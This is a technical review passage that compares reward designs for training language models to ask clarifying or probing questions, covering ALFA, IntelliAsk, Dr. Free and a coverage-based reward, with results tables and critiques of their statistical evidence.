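In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) compared dividing question quality into separate attributes with treating it as a whole. Their method, ALFA, trains models to ask follow-up questions about a patient's complaint and divides quality into six attributes. Clarity, focus and answerability apply in any field, while medical accuracy, diagnostic relevance and avoiding wording that steers toward one diagnosis are specific to medicine.

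"Answerable" here means suited to the patient's expertise. For example, most patients could answer "Do you get short of breath when lying flat?" but not "Do you have orthopnea?", because they don't know the technical term. A check like CLARITI's would treat the two wordings alike, because the same sentence in the patient's record answers both.

ALFA uses pairs of better and worse questions for each of six attributes, rather than scoring each question on six scales. Li and colleagues started with 4,463 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. For each attribute, a language model wrote a better and a worse version of every question, and the original and its two rewrites formed three pairs. A judge rejected 13.9% of the pairs because the intended difference wasn't clear, which left 69,141.

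Li and colleagues tried three ways of merging the attributes. *Data mixing* pools all the pairs and trains one generator on them. *Reward fusion* trains a separate reward model for each attribute and averages the six models' parameters. *Policy fusion* trains a separate generator for each attribute and averages the six generators' parameters. They did not try adding up the six scores, as CLARITI would, because PPO would have needed to keep six reward models in memory. The other training algorithm in the table, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. It makes the better question in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

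| Merging method, 3B model | Preferred to untrained model | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing, DPO | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| Policy fusion, DPO | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Data mixing, PPO | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| Reward fusion, PPO | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Policy fusion, PPO | 64.8% | 86.8% |

The middle column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's question. For the last column, the generator questioned a simulated patient in 302 cases, and a separate model then chose a diagnosis or other answer from four options. Accuracy was lowest with the questions that GPT-4o preferred most often. Medical experts preferred them too, so GPT-4o's judgments weren't simply wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated patient couldn't answer the better questions because it had only the information in the original forum thread. CLARITI's simulated user has the same limitation. Raters may also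 have favored messages that asked for more, since the paper's example of a top-rated question is three questions in one.

To test the value of splitting, Li and colleagues trained another model on pairs that differed only in overall quality:

| Training | 3B accuracy | 8B accuracy | 3B preferred | 8B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
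| One overall quality | 83.8% | 85.8% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| Six attributes, policy fusion | 87.8% | 88.1% | 65.0% | 65.1% |

Splitting the reward improved diagnostic accuracy at both model sizes, but the judge did not prefer the resulting questions. Experts gave the two 3B versions identical scores in one comparison and slightly preferred the version trained on overall quality in another.

The accuracy gains are 12 and 7 cases out of 302. The standard error of such a difference is nearly three percentage points, so chance could explain either gain. The training data also differed in size, with 12,939 pairs for the overall-quality model and more than five times as many for the six attributes together. Each of the six generators in policy fusion had only 10,000 to 13,000 pairs, which makes that comparison fairer, but averaging six models may help regardless of what they were trained on. A fairer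 test would average six generators that each learned overall quality from different rewrites.

The results of removing attributes also seem very noisy. Removing any one attribute lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 87.8% to between 81.8% and 85.1%, but removing clarity, focus and answerability together lowered it only to 86.1%. It would be surprising if removing all three really did less harm than removing one of them.

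### Peer-review questions and learned checks

A good question about a research paper may have no answer in any text, so a judge can't check it by looking the answer up. In that case, a developer can collect human ratings and train a model to predict them. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, rated questions about papers submitted to a machine-learning conference on three yes/no criteria:

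- *Effort*: answering takes thought, and a sentence copied from the paper won't do.
- *Evidence*: the question probes a particular result, assumption or argument.
- *Grounding*: the question concerns the paper's actual methods or claims. "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?" fails because it would fit almost any paper in the field.

They had first tried a five-point scale, but more than 85% of the ratings were at one end or the other. They trained a reward model on 572 rated question-paper pairs. The model has a separate small network for each criterion, on top of a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. The reward is the number of criteria the model predicts the question will meet.

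The learned checks agreed with the human ratings 72% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5 and 32% for GPT-4.1, which had only instructions. If the four sources of questions were equally common, the average ratings imply that approving every question would be right about 25% of the time and rejecting every question about 75%. Most of the questions were bad, so GPT-4.1 seems to have approved far too many. The learned model was more than 70% accurate on both "yes" and "no" ratings, so it did not just reject everything.

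Learning the checks therefore made them stricter. They also take little compute to run, and training them took under 30 minutes on one GPU. But a developer can't see what a learned check rewards by reading it, as they can with a prompt. A learned check may also reproduce its raters' tastes. Here the raters were the paper's own authors, although they didn't know who or what had written each question. A developer in another field would probably need new ratings.

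Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter question generator with GRPO. According to the same reward model, the results were:

| Model | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Qwen3-32B) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| After training (IntelliAsk) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The total nearly doubled, but the evidence score did not improve. A developer who saw only the total could easily have missed this. The separate scores revealed the problem, but because the reward was their sum, the generator could still increase it without improving the evidence score.

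Human raters gave IntelliAsk a total of 0.66, a little more than the reward model did, so there is no sign that training had merely exploited the reward model's errors. They gave 0.60 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 to o3 and 1.57 to questions by human reviewers. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate reviewers' questions worked much less well. The model copied the reviewers' tone, but its total rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a model of the same size trained with the reward. Sharma and colleagues did not train a generator on a single overall rating.

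### Questions that need several sources

Self-play systems often reward a question for being difficult, measured by how often the solver gets it wrong. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail badly when training a model to search for information. They examined Dr. Zero, an earlier system that was supposed to write questions requiring several searches. With one model, 96% of the answers were already in the passage the question writer started from.

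Dr. Free replaces the difficulty reward with a measure of whether a question needs all its sources. The question writer receives a chain of linked facts with a passage for each, such as a novel, its author and the author's birthplace. It has to write a question whose answer is the last item. A model with fixed parameters then estimates how probable the correct answer is, given all the passages and given several shortcuts. The shortcuts are no passage at all, the starting passage, the results of one search, and each passage alone. The gain is

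$$g = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages}) - \max_{\text{shortcuts}} \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shortcut})$$

where the log probabilities are averages per token. Subtracting the best shortcut is the same as comparing all the passages with each shortcut separately and keeping the smallest gain. The formula is therefore a minimum, and a question that defeats three shortcuts gets no credit if the fourth one works.

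The reward also has a format score between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the output has the right parts and the right answer. The full reward is

$$r = 0.2 \times \text{format} + \begin{cases} 3\tanh\left(\max(0,g)/3\right) & \text{if the output passes both gates} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gates require a perfect format score and an answer that appears in a suitable passage. For multi-step questions, that passage can't be the starting passage. The tanh function keeps very large gains from dominating.

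Suppose the question is "In which town was the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* born?" Given the passages about the novel and about George Orwell, a model might assign the correct answer a probability of 0.9. Given only the passage about Orwell, it might still assign 0.85, because it can identify the novel's author without the other passage. The gain is only log(0.9/0.85), or 0.06, and the reward is about 0.26. For an obscure novel, the probabilities might be 0.8 with both passages and 0.2 with the best shortcut. The gain would be 1.39 and the reward about 1.50.

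To find out whether difficulty was still needed, Qian and colleagues trained solvers on questions from several versions of the system and averaged their accuracy over seven tests:

| Reward for the question writer | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 37.5% |
| Difficulty instead of the gain | 34.3% |
| Gain plus difficulty | 34.0% |
| Gain without the one-search shortcut | 36.0% |
| Gain without the no-passage shortcut | 33.0% |
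| Gain without the single-passage shortcuts | 32.1% |
| Gain without the starting-passage shortcut | 31.6% |
| No reward training | 30.6% |

Adding a difficulty term to the reward made the result worse, so fewer terms were enough. Leaving difficulty out also made training the question writer more than seven times faster, because the solver no longer had to attempt every question. But the gain reward itself combines several tests, and three of the four versions with a test removed did worse than the difficulty reward. Format and grounding rules alone would not have been enough, since they only determine which questions can receive credit for the gain.

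Like CLARITI, Dr. Free gives its main reward only to outputs that meet basic requirements. With Dr. Free's gain, however, success on one test cannot make up for failure on another, as it can with CLARITI's average.

### Rewarding coverage in a conversation

CLARITI's reward leaves out coverage of the missing information, but Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) rewarded it directly in *When and What to Ask*. They removed details from exam-style questions and kept a list of what was missing. At each turn before the last, their 7-billion-parameter model received 1.0 for asking about every detail on the list, 0.8 for asking about some but not all, −0.8 for asking about none, and −2 for answering too early. On the last turn, it received 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and −2 for asking another question.

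After training, the model obtained every detail before answering in 67.9% of conversations, up from 21.4%. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, but asking better questions accounts for only part of that gain. When the model received the complete questions, its average accuracy on the same four subject areas also rose, from about 56% to 74%. The gap between complete and incomplete questions shrank from about 22 points to 13.

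The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On another benchmark, it answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, compared with 100% before training, although judging by the percentages there were probably only eight such requests. A second model, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct users' false statements, asked unnecessary questions in 46.3% of the conversations that tested this skill. One reason may be that the published formula has no penalty for asking about details the user has already given. Coverage would be a useful addition to CLARITI's reward, but it would not replace the non-redundancy check. Zhao and colleagues did not test other reward values or compare their reward with one based only on the final answer.

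### One word, several checks

Most of these rewards measure something like redundancy, answerability or relevance, but the definitions differ so much that a developer can't simply reuse a check from another task.

| Questions about | Redundant if | Answerable if | Relevant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | The visible report contains the answer | The complete report contains the answer | That kind of information tends to help with repairs |
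| Claims | The verdict is the same without the answer | The document fully answers it | The answer can change the verdict |
| Medical complaints | Not scored | The patient can understand and answer it | The answer would help narrow down the diagnosis |
| Research papers | A sentence from the paper answers it | Not scored | It probes a particular result or argument |
| Linked passages | One passage, one search or the model's memory is enough | All the passages together make the answer probable | Not scored |

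The approaches conflict most over questions that the visible text already answers. Sharma and colleagues penalize them, as does CLARITI, but claim checking requires them. The approaches agree more about generic questions. CLARITI's diversity check, the grounding criterion for research papers and the rule that a sub-question must name something specific in the claim all count against a question that would fit any input. Only CLARITI and the claim-checking model score how much the questions differ from one another.

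There is less evidence that splitting the reward itself helps than the number of successful systems suggests. In ALFA's comparison, splitting did better on diagnosis but not on human judgments of question quality. Dr. Free's experiments show that the choice of what to measure can matter more than the number of terms. In the software-agent comparison by Sun and colleagues, splitting saved users effort but did not do better on task success.

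IntelliAsk would be convenient for a cleaner test. Sharma and colleagues could ask the same raters for one overall judgment of each of the 572 questions, train a second reward model on those judgments, and use it to train another generator from the same starting point. New human ratings of both generators' questions would show whether separating the three criteria had helped.
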